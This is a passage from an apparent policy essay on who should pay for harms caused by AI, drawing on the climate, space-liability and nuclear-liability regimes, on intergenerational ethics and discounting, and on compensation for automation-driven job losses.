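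The Court accepted that states' burdens should differ according to their historical emissions, current emissions and present capabilities. It also treated development as a spectrum along which countries move over time, with many states between the richest and the least developed. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, considers the recognition of historical emissions a significant advance, since governments had kept it out of the operative text of the climate treaties. But when the Court explained how much care each state must take, it relied mainly on capability. Rajamani calls the omission of historical emissions there "telling", and three of the judges criticised the Court's cautious treatment of differentiation in separate opinions.

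The climate negotiator Wassim Dbouk objects in ReliefWeb's *Whose Responsibility?* that poor countries lose an argument if history has no clear effect on what states must do, because their requests for money then look more like requests for help than claims for something owed. This would matter less for preventing AI harm, because the United States and China built most of the frontier models and also have the most capacity to control them. It would matter more for compensation, because a rich country such as Norway could pay but has no frontier developer.

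### How much of this applies to AI

The opinion is about the environment, so it applies directly to emissions from data centres. For other AI harms, a claimant would have to rely on the broader *Corfu Channel* rule, which protects the rights of states. Kenya has a right not to have foreigners attack its hospitals, but the Philippines has no right to keep its call-centre contracts, just as France has no right to keep selling wine to Japan. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm also cover only harm through "physical consequences". A claim over lost work would therefore fail even if the United States had not taken reasonable care.

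*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the right to life gives states a duty to regulate AI. Human rights treaties oblige states to protect people from private threats as well as from the state's own officials. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors one of these treaties, extended this duty to reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies. In a later case about islanders in the Torres Strait, it considered dangers from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that a state can also be responsible when activities it controls seriously harm people abroad.

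The article then adds the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying precautions when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. It concludes that states must assess the risk that AI could cause human extinction and regulate developers, for example through licensing and supervision. If an AI system killed people, the state would have to investigate and prosecute those responsible.

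The argument is strongest where it holds governments responsible for failing to control private firms, and the Court's opinion later supported similar reasoning. It is weaker on precaution. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that lawyers still disagreed about whether precaution was a general principle of international law, and some scholars would confine it to the environment. The Court used precaution to help determine how much care due diligence requires, which falls short of recognizing a separate duty to act. The European Court of Human Rights has also required a "real and immediate risk" to life in cases about police protection. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* replies that this test is too narrow for dangers to society at large, and cites rulings on waste sites and reservoirs in which the same court was less demanding.

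A clearer scientific consensus would help. The climate opinion relied heavily on reports from the UN's climate panel, and nothing comparable yet exists for the chance that AI causes extinction. But regulation can be justified without agreement about extinction. If tests by several governments showed that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, a state that let a company release it without safeguards would find it hard to claim it had taken reasonable care.

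Even then, the right to life would support rules, investigations and compensation for deaths, but not payments for lost wages. The UN climate convention also requires states to report their greenhouse gas emissions, which gives courts a starting point for dividing responsibility for the damage, but no state reports how much harm its AI companies do.

### Harm without a breach

A firm can cause a disaster abroad even if its home government took every reasonable precaution. Because due diligence requires only care, such a disaster may involve no breach of international law. The Court expressly left this kind of harm out of its opinion.

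Under the International Law Commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss from hazardous activities, states should make sure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation. They should do this by making the operator liable without proof of fault, requiring it to carry insurance or other financial security, and setting up industry funds where appropriate. If that is not enough, the state where the activity took place should make sure more money is available. Foreign victims should have the same access to that state's courts as its own citizens.

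Suppose an AI-designed pathogen escapes from a laboratory and causes $3 billion of harm in neighbouring countries. If the laboratory's insurance pays $1 billion and an industry fund pays $500 million, then under the principles the home state should pay the remaining $1.5 billion or make someone else pay it. This order is sensible because the public pays only after those who ran the risk. But the principles are not binding. They also cover only death, injury, and damage to property and the environment, so they too would leave out the workers in Manila.

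### The launching state pays

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are responsible for their companies' activities in space and must authorise and supervise them. The Liability Convention of 1972 makes the "launching state" pay for damage. The term covers any state that launches an object or buys the launch, and any state whose territory or facility is used, so liability can fall on both the home state and the state where the launch takes place. If Kenya buys a launch from French Guiana, both Kenya and France are launching states. A victim's government can claim the full amount from either, and the two can then settle their shares.

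The launching state is liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if it took every precaution. For collisions in space, the claimant has to show fault. The victim's government normally has a year to present a claim. If negotiations fail, either side can ask for a claims commission, but the commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound by it.

Only one accident has led to a major claim under the convention. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability.

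Canada's claim was about as easy as such a case can be. Nobody disputed whose satellite it was or that it had caused the contamination, and most of the costs were documented expenses from one operation. Canada still waited three years and recovered about a fifth of what it had spent. The result shows that a rival superpower may pay under a strict rule, but it is weak evidence of how governments would behave if the bill were $50 billion.

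An AI version of this rule would make both the United States and Norway liable for the model in the earlier example, leaving them to agree on their shares. Victims could then claim against a solvent government, and Norway would have a reason to check how its data centres are used. The comparison fails once other people modify a model. Nobody rebuilds a satellite after launch, but thousands of firms may adapt a downloaded model, and it would be harsh to hold the original developer's government liable for everything they do with it. Governments also ran nearly all launches in 1972, whereas a state that accepted the same rule for AI would be liable for damage caused by private firms. It would need to make those firms buy insurance, as the United States now does with commercial launch companies.

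### The nuclear operator pays first

Nuclear law places responsibility on the company first. In the 1950s the American government wanted private companies to build reactors, but, as Tran explains, companies and insurers hesitated because one accident could cost more than they could pay. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy the private insurance then available, about $60 million, and promised up to $500 million more from the federal government.

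Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with money from the industry. Each large reactor site now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The Lawfare proposal for frontier developers to share the cost of a catastrophe uses the same idea, but only a handful of firms could contribute, compared with the owners of nearly a hundred reactors.

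The main international treaties on nuclear liability are the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. WNTI's *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026), from the nuclear transport industry, traces both to the need for an international framework to compensate victims. Both treaties "channel" liability to the reactor's operator, so victims claim only against the operator, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, and they don't have to prove fault. Victims normally sue in the country where the accident happened.

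Under the Paris system, the operator's insurance covers at least the first €700 million. The country with the reactor provides the next €500 million, and all member countries together provide another €300 million.

| Total damage | Operator | Country with the reactor | All members | Not covered by these layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €500m | €500m | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| €1bn | €700m | €300m | €0 | €0 |
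| €2bn | €700m | €500m | €300m | €500m |

Channelling simplifies claims and lets suppliers do business without also insuring against the same accident, but it lets a careless supplier escape liability. Tran reports that Germany and Austria contested this during the drafting of the Paris Convention. Time limits also exclude some victims. Property claims generally expire after ten years, although later changes allow thirty years for claims over death and injury.

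The treaties also leave some victims unprotected. The Soviet Union belonged to neither treaty when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to farmers elsewhere in Europe who had to destroy contaminated food. Until a protocol linked the two treaties after that accident, members of the Paris treaty did not automatically owe anything to victims in Vienna treaty countries.

For AI, the hardest question is who the "operator" would be. A reactor has one operator, which controls the site and usually has substantial assets. Tran notes that the firm deploying an AI model may be a start-up in a poor country. Channelling claims to such a firm would protect the developer and leave the victims with claims against a company that has no assets to compensate them. Channelling claims to the developer makes more sense for catastrophes, if the developer still runs the model on its own machines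 and can shut it down.

Tran also compares nuclear power with two schemes for faster crises. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an international programme paid people in poorer countries who suffered serious side effects from donated vaccines, regardless of who was at fault. This let manufacturers ship vaccines quickly and gave victims a remedy even where courts barely functioned. In financial crises, the International Monetary Fund lends to governments because delay can spread the damage. Public money is easier to defend in these cases than for AI, since vaccines also protect people who don't take them, and a bank's collapse can ruin people who never used it. If the public covers AI firms' losses while shareholders keep the profits, the firms have less reason to be careful. That is a good argument for using public money only as a last resort and charging the firms for it, as now happens in the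 US nuclear industry.

### A formula for sharing the cost

After Chernobyl, governments negotiated another treaty, open to countries in the Paris system, the Vienna system or neither. Under the IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998), adopted in 1997, the country with the reactor must first make at least 300 million special drawing rights (roughly $410 million) available, but it can require the operator to provide the money. According to a UK government memorandum (2025), Britain would meet the requirement through the €700 million that its operators already have to cover.

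If claims exceed the first layer, all the members contribute to an international fund. Each state's contribution, in special drawing rights, is:

contribution of state *i* = 300 × *N*ᵢ + (*u*ᵢ ÷ *U*) × 10% × (300 × *N*)

*N*ᵢ is the state's reactor capacity in megawatts of heat, and *N* is the total for all members. *u*ᵢ is the state's percentage on the UN scale of assessments, and *U* is the sum of the members' percentages. The first part charges states for running reactors, and the second adds another 10% of that total, shared among states mainly by ability to pay.

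Suppose the members together have 500,000 megawatts of reactor capacity and pay 50 per cent of the UN budget. State A and State B each pay 5 per cent of that budget, but only State A has reactors.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor capacity | 50,000 megawatts | None |
| Contribution for reactors | 15 million | 0 |
| Contribution by UN percentage | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Total, in special drawing rights | 16.5 million | 1.5 million |

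State A pays eleven times as much as State B. The fund totals 165 million, so if an accident cost 500 million, the two layers would cover 465 million and leave 35 million unpaid. The IAEA explains that the fund grows as more countries join, especially those with reactors. States without reactors that pay the minimum UN rate owe nothing. The IAEA adds that half of the fund is reserved for damage outside the country where the accident happened.

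The treaty also limits what a state pays for another state's accident. Its share normally cannot exceed its UN percentage plus 8 percentage points, although this ceiling rises when the members have a lot of reactor capacity. State A's share of 10 per cent is below its ceiling of 13 per cent, so the limit does not affect it.

An AI fund could use the same formula with computing power in place of reactor capacity. If every UN member joined and the shares of AI supercomputing cited earlier (75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China) were accurate, the formula would assign the United States about 70 per cent and China about 15 per cent. But after an accident with a Chinese model, the basic ceiling would limit the United States to 30 per cent, and the fund would lose about two-fifths of its money. After an accident with an American model, the ceiling would not apply and the United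 States would owe its full 70 per cent. The ceiling gives some protection against paying for a rival's mistakes, but it leaves a much smaller fund for the victims.

### Would AI rivals join?

The United States joined the nuclear convention partly to protect its exporters. U.S. Code's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage contingent cost allocation* lists lower potential liability for American suppliers among the benefits, and treats the duty to contribute to compensation as what the country accepts in return. AI developers could want a similar arrangement, because a firm that sells in a hundred countries might prefer one court and a known limit on liability to a hundred sets of rules.

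At present, however, developers have little to fear from most foreign courts, so they would gain little from that protection. Tran expects competition between the United States and China to make agreement difficult, because each may distrust the other's figures and prefer to let other countries bear the risk. Computing power is also harder to count and easier to hide than reactors, and the same machines may serve both an army and a software company. China stayed out of both the Paris and Vienna systems, so it would start without even a practice of sharing the costs of nuclear accidents.

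A narrower scheme might stand a better chance. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes binding rules only for loss of control over frontier systems and for their misuse in biological, cyber or military attacks. The rules would apply to very large models with dangerous capabilities, whoever built them. Its precedent is the agreement after the 2008 financial crisis to set extra requirements for banks whose failure could endanger the whole system, while leaving most other banking rules to each country.

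Stauffacher also thinks that countries without frontier developers will want access to AI in return for supporting such rules. Offering access may help win votes at the United Nations, but countries with no AI industry would already have a good reason to join a compensation fund, since they would pay little and could receive a lot. To join, the United States and China would each need to believe that the other might cause an accident on its territory, or that lawsuits would cost its firms more than the fund.

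The best evidence that this was happening would be developers lobbying for a treaty, because they would probably do so only after foreign claims had become expensive or insurers had refused to cover them. Governments could also show interest through smaller first steps, such as letting inspectors check how much computing power their firms use, giving foreign victims equal access to their courts, and requiring developers' insurance to cover harm abroad. If Washington and Beijing agreed to warn each other about AI accidents but rejected every clause on compensation, they would probably be seeking safety without liability, as rich countries did with the climate loss and damage fund.

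Even willing governments can take a long time to bring a treaty into force. The nuclear convention could not take effect until it had at least five members with a combined 400,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. It met that threshold in 2015, eighteen years after governments adopted it.

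## What can one generation owe another?

When the nuclear convention took effect in 2015, people born in the year governments adopted it were turning eighteen. They would soon pay taxes towards a promise that older people had made. AI could raise this problem both for the people who pay and for the people who are harmed. Suppose a medical model released in 2027 is still harming patients in Kenya in 2060. Neither a 25-year-old American taxpayer nor a 25-year-old Kenyan patient would have been alive when regulators allowed the release. The taxpayer may object to paying for the harm, and it is unclear what anybody in 2027 could have owed the patient.

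### Paying for what predecessors did

In *Past emissions and distributive climate duties*, Gosseries (2024) rejects both inherited blame and the beneficiary-pays principle, which Gosseries had defended in a 2004 paper using the free-riding argument. Caney quotes the view that nobody is morally responsible for acts that took place before they were born or, to some degree, before they grew up. Courts normally make people pay for somebody else's act only if they had a duty to supervise that person, as parents do with small children, and nobody could have supervised their own grandparents.

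Caney replies that firms are agents too, so if the developer of the medical model still exists in 2060, the agent that pays is the one that released the model. Gosseries accepts that courts may make the company pay, because a company that expects to pay later will behave better now, but doubts that anyone can blame its managers in 2060 for what their predecessors did. In practice, both philosophers would let the Kenyan patient sue.

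The money would still come from shareholders, some of them born after 2027. If investors already expect a $10 billion claim, a company otherwise worth $100 billion should sell for about $90 billion, so later shareholders get a discount for taking on the claim. They get no discount if nobody yet knows about the harm, but they can't lose more than they paid for the shares.

Caney is more doubtful about holding citizens liable for what their state did. This would require that all citizens had a meaningful chance to shape the policy on equal terms, that unelected companies did not determine it, that nobody manipulated the voters, and that the state's policies serve everyone's interests impartially. American AI policy might fail several of these conditions. Even if a state met them all, it would be hard to explain why a policy binds people who were too young to vote on it.

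States often bind later taxpayers. In 1835 Britain borrowed money to compensate slave owners for the abolition of slavery, and it finished repaying the debt in 2015, with help from taxpayers born in the 1990s. If governments didn't honour their predecessors' commitments, none could borrow for long or sign a lasting treaty, and young citizens benefit from both. But the British money went to the owners and none of it to the people they had enslaved. The need for continuity explains why a state should honour a valid debt after the original voters have died, but it doesn't settle whether the debt was valid.

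Caney also asks about people whose lives overlap. Martha lived from 1940 to 2020 and Angharad was born in 1970, so Angharad was an adult for 32 years of Martha's life. If it is unfair to charge Angharad for Martha's emissions before 1970, it seems equally unfair to charge her for Martha's later emissions. Gosseries largely agrees, since people have little power over their contemporaries, especially when they are young. This matters more for AI than for Victorian coal, because many taxpayers in 2060 will have been children in 2027, with no more control over the developer than the unborn had.

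### Inherited gains

The argument from inherited gains avoids blaming anyone for the past. Gosseries discusses an example by the philosopher Göran Duus-Otterström, in which Andrew spreads a false rumour about Betty's café to help Clare, who knows nothing about it. Betty's customers move to Clare's café. Dave's café gains just as many customers because its surroundings have become prettier. Duus-Otterström thinks that Clare has more reason than Dave to help Betty, because otherwise Andrew's plan succeeds.

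Gosseries answers that both owners were lucky. If Clare's special duty depends on Andrew's intention, she has no such duty in a version where Andrew only wanted to hurt Betty, although she gains exactly as much. Gosseries would mostly treat damage done by earlier generations like a natural disaster, and divide the cost according to how well off people are now. Caney gives the past more weight, at least where the firm that did the damage still exists.

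Estate law offers a simpler way to reach inherited money. In England and America, a dead person's debts come out of the estate before the heirs receive anything. If an AI founder leaves $10 million and owes $4 million, the heirs get $6 million. If the founder owes $12 million, they get nothing, but they don't have to pay the remaining $2 million. This seems fair to the heirs, who never had a claim to money that the founder owed to somebody else. This approach works only if the founder owed the money.

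### When the developer has closed or been sold

The argument from lasting institutions depends on the institution lasting. If one company buys all the shares of another or merges with it, the old liabilities generally carry over. If it buys only the models and the equipment, American law usually leaves the liabilities with the seller, except in cases of fraud or when the same business continues under a new name.

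Suppose the developer of the medical model sells its models for $5 billion, pays the money to its shareholders and dissolves. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, people can generally sue a company for three years after it dissolves, and shareholders may have to return some of what they received. Somebody injured in 2060 would almost certainly be too late to sue.

AI companies have also found ways to combine without a formal takeover. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the developer Inflection and paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. After a similar deal, the old firm could be left with all the liabilities and few assets.

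One remedy is to make whoever buys a model responsible for the harm it has caused, as Vermont's climate law does with successor firms. But a company that could have repaired a dangerous model might then refuse to buy it. It would be better to keep part of the sale price in a trust for later victims. In a $5 billion sale, ten per cent would put $500 million in the trust, and the buyer would know the cost in advance.

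### Parfit's non-identity problem

Suppose a country can automate its power grid quickly or slowly. The fast plan cuts electricity bills at once, but the last human operators retire without training anyone. In 2110 the system begins to fail in ways nobody understands, and for decades people have power for only a few hours a day. The slow plan costs more and keeps a trained staff.

Lena, born in 2095 under the fast plan, spends most of her life with these blackouts. Her life is hard but worth living. The fast plan affected which jobs people took, where they lived, whom they met and when they had children. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child. After seventy years, hardly anyone born under the fast plan would also have been born under the slow one. Lena would never have existed if the country had chosen the slow plan, so the fast plan did not make her worse off, even though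 it seems to have wronged her.

This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit, James Woodward and Gregory Kavka made well known in the early 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces it to a conflict between three beliefs. The first is that an act can be wrong only if it makes somebody worse off. The second is that giving a person a flawed but worthwhile life does not make them worse off if they could not otherwise have existed. The third is that choices like the fast plan are wrong.

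The non-identity problem mainly affects large policies, including most decisions about how fast to adopt AI. It does not arise for every harm to people not yet born. Suppose an engineer in 2027 leaves a flaw in the software of a remote dam, and the dam floods a village in 2110. Correcting the flaw would have taken an afternoon and probably would not have changed who was born in the village, so the villagers can complain in the ordinary way that the engineer made them worse off.

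### Rights, thresholds and impersonal duties

Some philosophers reply that Lena has rights, and that violating a right is wrong even if the victim is no worse off overall. In an article in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022), Christoph Herrler argues that all present and future people are entitled to a minimum standard of living, including food, water and a safe environment. Critics can object that Lena would gladly give up her right to reliable electricity in order to exist, but being glad about the result does not always cancel a wrong. A man who meets his wife while wrongly imprisoned can be happy about the marriage and still demand an apology from the court.

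A related reply redefines harm so that an act harms people if it leaves them below a decent threshold, whatever would have happened otherwise. Corvino (2025), in *The burden-sharing implications of the fixed-identity argument in climate ethics*, illustrates this with a woman driving home while a murderer waits for her there. Another driver hits her car and disables her, and the police arrest the murderer while she is in hospital. The driver still wronged her, even though the crash saved her life.

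What the older generation owes then depends on where the minimum is set. Suppose it is 50 on some scale of well-being. The fast plan gives people in 2110 a score of 51, and the slow plan would have given a different set of people 90. As Gosseries points out about a similar proposal, the older generation could answer that it left its successors one unit above the minimum.

A third group of philosophers gives up the idea that every wrong must have a victim. They think the slow plan is better because the people living under it have better lives, whoever they are. This reply is easy to apply to the scores of 51 and 90, but harder when the populations differ in size. Anyone who adds up well-being might prefer 20 billion people at 51 to 10 billion at 90, and few of us would make that choice.

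Unruh's *On our special relationship with future generations* starts from parenthood. Those who cause a child to exist have the first responsibility for protecting it, and each generation causes the next to exist. Ideally every generation would do a small part, but Unruh thinks some dangers, such as surveillance technology that undermines democracy, cannot be left to later generations.

On all these views, it is wrong to adopt a plan that leaves people without safe water. The views differ mainly on futures that are comfortable but worse than they could have been. A government deciding whether to prevent a severe AI harm therefore doesn't need to know which reply is correct.

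### People who are already alive

Many of the people whom AI may harm have already been born. On the UN's population projections, roughly two-thirds of the people living in 2050 and two-fifths of those living in 2075 are alive today. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and prevents $30 billion of harm, which would be spread evenly over everyone alive when it occurs. The precaution saves people alive today about $20 billion if the harm would come in 2050, and about $12 billion if it would come in 2075. Before any discounting, either amount is enough to justify the cost. If the harm would come in 2140, the precaution saves them almost nothing, because almost all of them will have died.

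The philosopher Lukas Tank made this argument about climate change in 2022. Corvino accepts that it justifies cutting emissions now, but shows that it changes who should pay for the damage. About a third of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry dates from before 1980, and most people alive today were conceived later. If those early emissions helped determine who was born, then on the ordinary view of harm they made none of these people worse off, and the countries responsible owe these people no compensation for those emissions. Somebody else has to pay for the damage they caused, probably whoever is richest. This would help the European Union, whose emissions before 1980 were more than six times China's.

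The same difficulty would arise with AI. Suppose two sisters, one born in 2025 and the other in 2030, both lose their jobs in 2050 because of a policy adopted in 2027. On the ordinary view, the elder sister could claim compensation, but the younger could not if the policy had affected when her parents conceived her. This result is hard to accept, which suggests that the argument from people already alive is enough for deciding whether to prevent a harm, but that a compensation scheme needs one of the other replies. In *On Partial Non-identity Cases, Teaching Frugality and Philosophy's Performativity* (2023), Gosseries also denies that such mixed cases make the other replies unnecessary. *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap?* (2025) argues that overlap between generations can justify more than Gosseries allows.

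Corvino considers one way the younger sister could claim compensation. Suppose the policy cost her mother a job in 2028, and somebody owed the mother compensation but still had not paid it in 2035. By then the younger sister existed, and the refusal to pay made her childhood poorer. Corvino thinks this argument fails for early carbon emissions, because people who did not know they owed anything cannot be at fault for failing to pay. AI developers would find that excuse harder to use, because they have warned publicly about lost work. The younger sister's loss would still be difficult to calculate, since her mother might have gone without things to protect her. The argument also works only if someone owed the mother compensation.

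### Leaving the bill to richer descendants

If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, the average person in fifty years will be about 2.7 times as rich as today. The ability-to-pay principle may therefore count against asking poorer people now to pay for the sake of richer people later. But average income could rise while the people AI harms stay poor, and a catastrophe could stop the growth. Injuring someone is also unjust even if the victim is rich, just as stealing from a rich person is.

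Broome and Foley (2015), in *A World Climate Bank*, propose a way to make future people pay for prevention while leaving them better off. They imagine that factories on Windward Island send smog to Leeward Island. The Leeward Islanders would pay to stop the smog, but the wind is too strong for them to send anything back. The Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, though, so they can cut the smog and keep some of the gifts as payment.

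The present generation also leaves gifts, such as roads and power lines. Suppose it spends $10 billion less on roads and uses the money to make AI-run hospitals safer. People in 2075 lose roads that would have been worth $15 billion to them, but the safer hospitals save them $40 billion. They are $25 billion better off, and nobody today consumes any less.

In a market economy, governments would do this by selling bonds. Investors who buy the bonds have less money for other projects, and interest rates rise until the least profitable projects stop. Broome and Foley point out that the taxpayers of 2075 would repay the bondholders of 2075, so the repayment would move money among people alive then, even though people call this borrowing from the future. The loss to future people as a whole is that they inherit fewer roads.

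Broome and Foley accept that the plan does not remove the injustice. If you harm someone every day until they pay you to stop, you have still wronged them. They defend the plan because decades of climate negotiations had failed to persuade living people to make sacrifices. That defense is weaker for AI, where governments could still make a few wealthy developers pay for prevention.

Other objections concern the promise that nobody loses. The philosopher Rob Lawlor thinks this promise rests on doubtful assumptions and that pursuing it could harm both present and future people. Arrhenius, in *A World Climate Bank*, a response to Broome and Foley, objects that the same total resources could leave each person badly off if many more people shared them. The non-identity problem also applies, since the bonds would change who is born. Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*,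 acknowledges that common notions of efficiency fail when the populations differ, and offers a replacement with less practical significance.

The time span would be less of an obstacle for AI harms than for climate change. Climate change unfolds over 200 to 400 years, so Broome and Foley want a new international bank that could sell bonds lasting perhaps 300 years. AI harms expected by 2075 would fall within the roughly 50 years that already counts as long-term in bond markets.

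### Saving for a loss in fifty years

A government could instead save now and compensate the victims later. The amount depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future sum counts for less today:

sum needed now = future loss ÷ (1 + rate)⁵⁰

For a loss of $1 billion in fifty years, this gives:

| Discount rate | Sum needed now |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 million |
| 1.25% | $537 million |
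| 3% | $228 million |
| 6% | $54 million |

Broome and Foley attribute the 1.25 per cent rate to the economist Nicholas Stern and the 6 per cent rate to William Nordhaus. Using Nordhaus's rate instead of Stern's cuts the sum by nine-tenths. Stern's rate is a judgment about how much weight the future deserves, while Nordhaus's is an estimate of what safe investments earn. A fund has to use the return it will actually earn. If it sets aside $54 million expecting 6 per cent but earns 3 per cent, it will have only about $238 million when the victims need $1 billion.

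The ethical rate often comes from a formula that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Here *δ* is the discount applied to a loss merely because it comes later, *g* is the growth of income per person, and *η* measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If *δ* is 0.5 per cent, *η* is 1.5 and incomes grow by 1.5 per cent a year, the rate is 2.75 per cent and the $1 billion loss counts as $258 million today. But if the incomes of the people who suffer the loss have not grown, the rate falls to 0.5 per cent and the loss counts as $779 million. Using average growth would therefore undervalue harm to anyone whose income falls behind because of AI.

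### Funds for nuclear waste and old reactors

The nuclear industry already saves for costs that arrive decades later. American reactor owners must put aside money to dismantle their reactors, usually in trusts they cannot spend on anything else. If dismantling will cost $1 billion in forty years and the trust earns 2 per cent above inflation, the owner must pay in about $16.6 million a year. Customers pay most of this through their electricity bills, and the money should be there even if the company fails.

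Developers could fund similar trusts for software that hospitals and power companies will still depend on after the developer has closed. The trust would pay engineers to repair security flaws or move customers to another system. As with dismantling a reactor, the cost can be estimated in advance and money can buy the remedy.

The American fund for nuclear waste has been less successful. From 1983, utilities paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, and in return the government promised to start collecting their waste by 1998. Politicians never agreed on where to bury it, so the waste is still at the power stations. The government stopped charging the fee in 2014, and the fund has grown to more than $40 billion. Taxpayers have paid the utilities more than $10 billion in damages for the delay.

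Advance funding fails completely when money cannot repair the harm. No fund can compensate people for extinction or buy back self-government from rulers who can no longer be removed. A disaster could also destroy the fund, since a trust invested in company shares would lose most of its value in a global collapse, just when people needed it. For irreversible harms, the money has to go into prevention.

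### Would people act differently if they knew?

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, tested whether people become less selfish when their behaviour trains an algorithm that will affect others later. They paired 322 participants from Goethe University Frankfurt in an online experiment. One person in each pair (the "dictator") chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with the other. An algorithm learned from these choices and made a 31st, which also counted towards both people's pay.

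Some dictators learned that their choices would also help train the algorithm for a future pair. In the "offspring" groups, the first pair later received an extra payment equal to half of what the algorithm gave the future pair. In the "switch" groups, the dictator had a 50 per cent chance of receiving the other person's share of a payment set by the algorithm.

| Group | Selfish choices | Selfish choices when the other person would lose |
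|---|---|---|
| Algorithm affects this pair only | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Also affects a future pair | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| Future pair, with shared payoffs | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| This pair only, with a possible switch | 63.9% | 58.2% |
| Future pair, with shared payoffs and a possible switch | 58.7% | 48.4% |

Telling dictators about the future pair, or giving them a share in its payoffs, did not significantly change how selfishly they chose. They became much less selfish only when they might also end up in the weaker position. Self-interest alone does not explain this, because a dictator who cared only about money would still have made the selfish choice about 80 per cent of the time when facing that risk.

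Each group had only 30 to 34 dictators, and average earnings were only about €13. The "future generation" was another set of participants. The difference between the two switch groups was also too uncertain to show that the future pair mattered by itself. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that warning developers about later victims will be enough. Making executives hold shares for twenty years, and forfeit them if a model causes serious harm, would come closer to the conditions under which the students changed their behaviour.

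### The UN Declaration on Future Generations

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* at a summit in New York in September 2024. It is a political declaration, so nobody can sue a state for ignoring it. States promised to obtain the benefits of new technologies and reduce the risks through "effective, inclusive and equitable governance at all levels". They also promised to bridge digital divides and to promote technology transfer on terms that both sides accept.

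To carry out these promises, governments agreed to assess the long-term effects of their policies, use better forecasts and invest in preparing for global shocks. They also agreed that the poorest and most vulnerable should not bear a disproportionate share of the costs. The Declaration repeats the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities for climate change but leaves it out of the promise on technology. It creates no fund, gives no formula for dividing costs, and does not mention liability or compensation for future harm. It goes a little further on the past, as governments pledge to take "effective measures to remedy past tragedies and their consequences".

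The Declaration defines future generations as those that "do not yet exist". This excludes today's children, who will probably suffer more from AI harms in the next few decades than anyone born later. The preamble does recognise children and young people as "agents of change".

The Secretary-General proposed a special envoy to represent future generations, but states agreed only to "take note" of the idea. According to the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, officials have prepared a job description and budget proposals. A year after the summit, *Why a UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, by SOIF, a group that promotes long-term planning, still called for the appointment. During its 83rd session, which begins in September 2028, the General Assembly will review what states have done.

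## Lost work: who should pay, and to whom

When a bank replaces its Manila call centre with software, the agents lose their wages, but the bank keeps the money it used to pay them. This differs from factory smoke ruining the neighbours' washing, where nobody gains the value the neighbours lose. Economists call the agents' loss a pecuniary externality, meaning a loss that reaches people only through prices, and usually think nobody owes compensation for it.

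### Is it a harm that anyone owes for?

One reason is that other people gain, often more than the workers lose. In the Philippine example, if the agents find other work paying $25 million, the total gain exceeds their loss by $15 million a year. New industries may also need the workers that old ones dismiss. DG Trésor, the French treasury, expects AI to replace some workers but also to raise productivity, which increases the demand for labour. It notes that new jobs made up for those that disappeared in earlier technological revolutions.

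Another reason is consistency. The call-centre agents in Manila do work that Americans used to do, but hardly anyone thinks they owe compensation to former staff in Ohio. If losing work to a cheaper competitor were a wrong, many of those owing compensation would be poor countries that grew by charging less.

The argument from total gains fails if the agents find no other work, because the gain is then too small to cover their loss. Even a clear overall gain may not help them. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging a change by whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. This test doesn't require the winners to pay anything. Taxes and benefits can spread gains within a country, as economists often point out, but Ohio and Manila have no shared tax system that could do this.

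The simplest reply to the economists, and a correct one, is that people without an income need help, whatever the reason. A worker whose employer went bankrupt through mismanagement needs it as much as one who lost a job to AI. Need is therefore a stronger argument for good unemployment benefits for everyone, and for foreign help to countries that cannot afford them, than for a special fund for AI.

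A second reply is that an occupation may shrink faster than its workers retire. If 3 per cent of them retire each year and employers stop hiring, the occupation can shrink by about a quarter in ten years without any dismissals. If it shrinks faster, people lose their jobs in mid-career. Averages over ten years can also hide sudden losses. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of a recession, when other employers are hiring less. It also warns that unemployment can lower a person's wages for years afterwards.

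But when an occupation shrinks slowly, without dismissals, it protects current workers by hiring fewer new ones, so the young bear the entire adjustment. A rule that compensated only for job losses that happen faster than workers can retire or retrain would give nothing to an eighteen-year-old who can't get a first job in a call centre.

Some people plan their lives around work that then disappears. A student may have borrowed money to train as a translator because translators earned a good living. Nobody promised that they always would, so the student has a weak claim against the developer of a translation model. The claim is stronger against a government that encouraged people to enter the trade, as the Philippine government did by giving tax incentives to call centres. The harm also varies with age. An eighteen-year-old can still choose another trade, a new graduate has paid for training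 but earned nothing from it, and a 45-year-old call-centre agent may have skills that no other employer wants.
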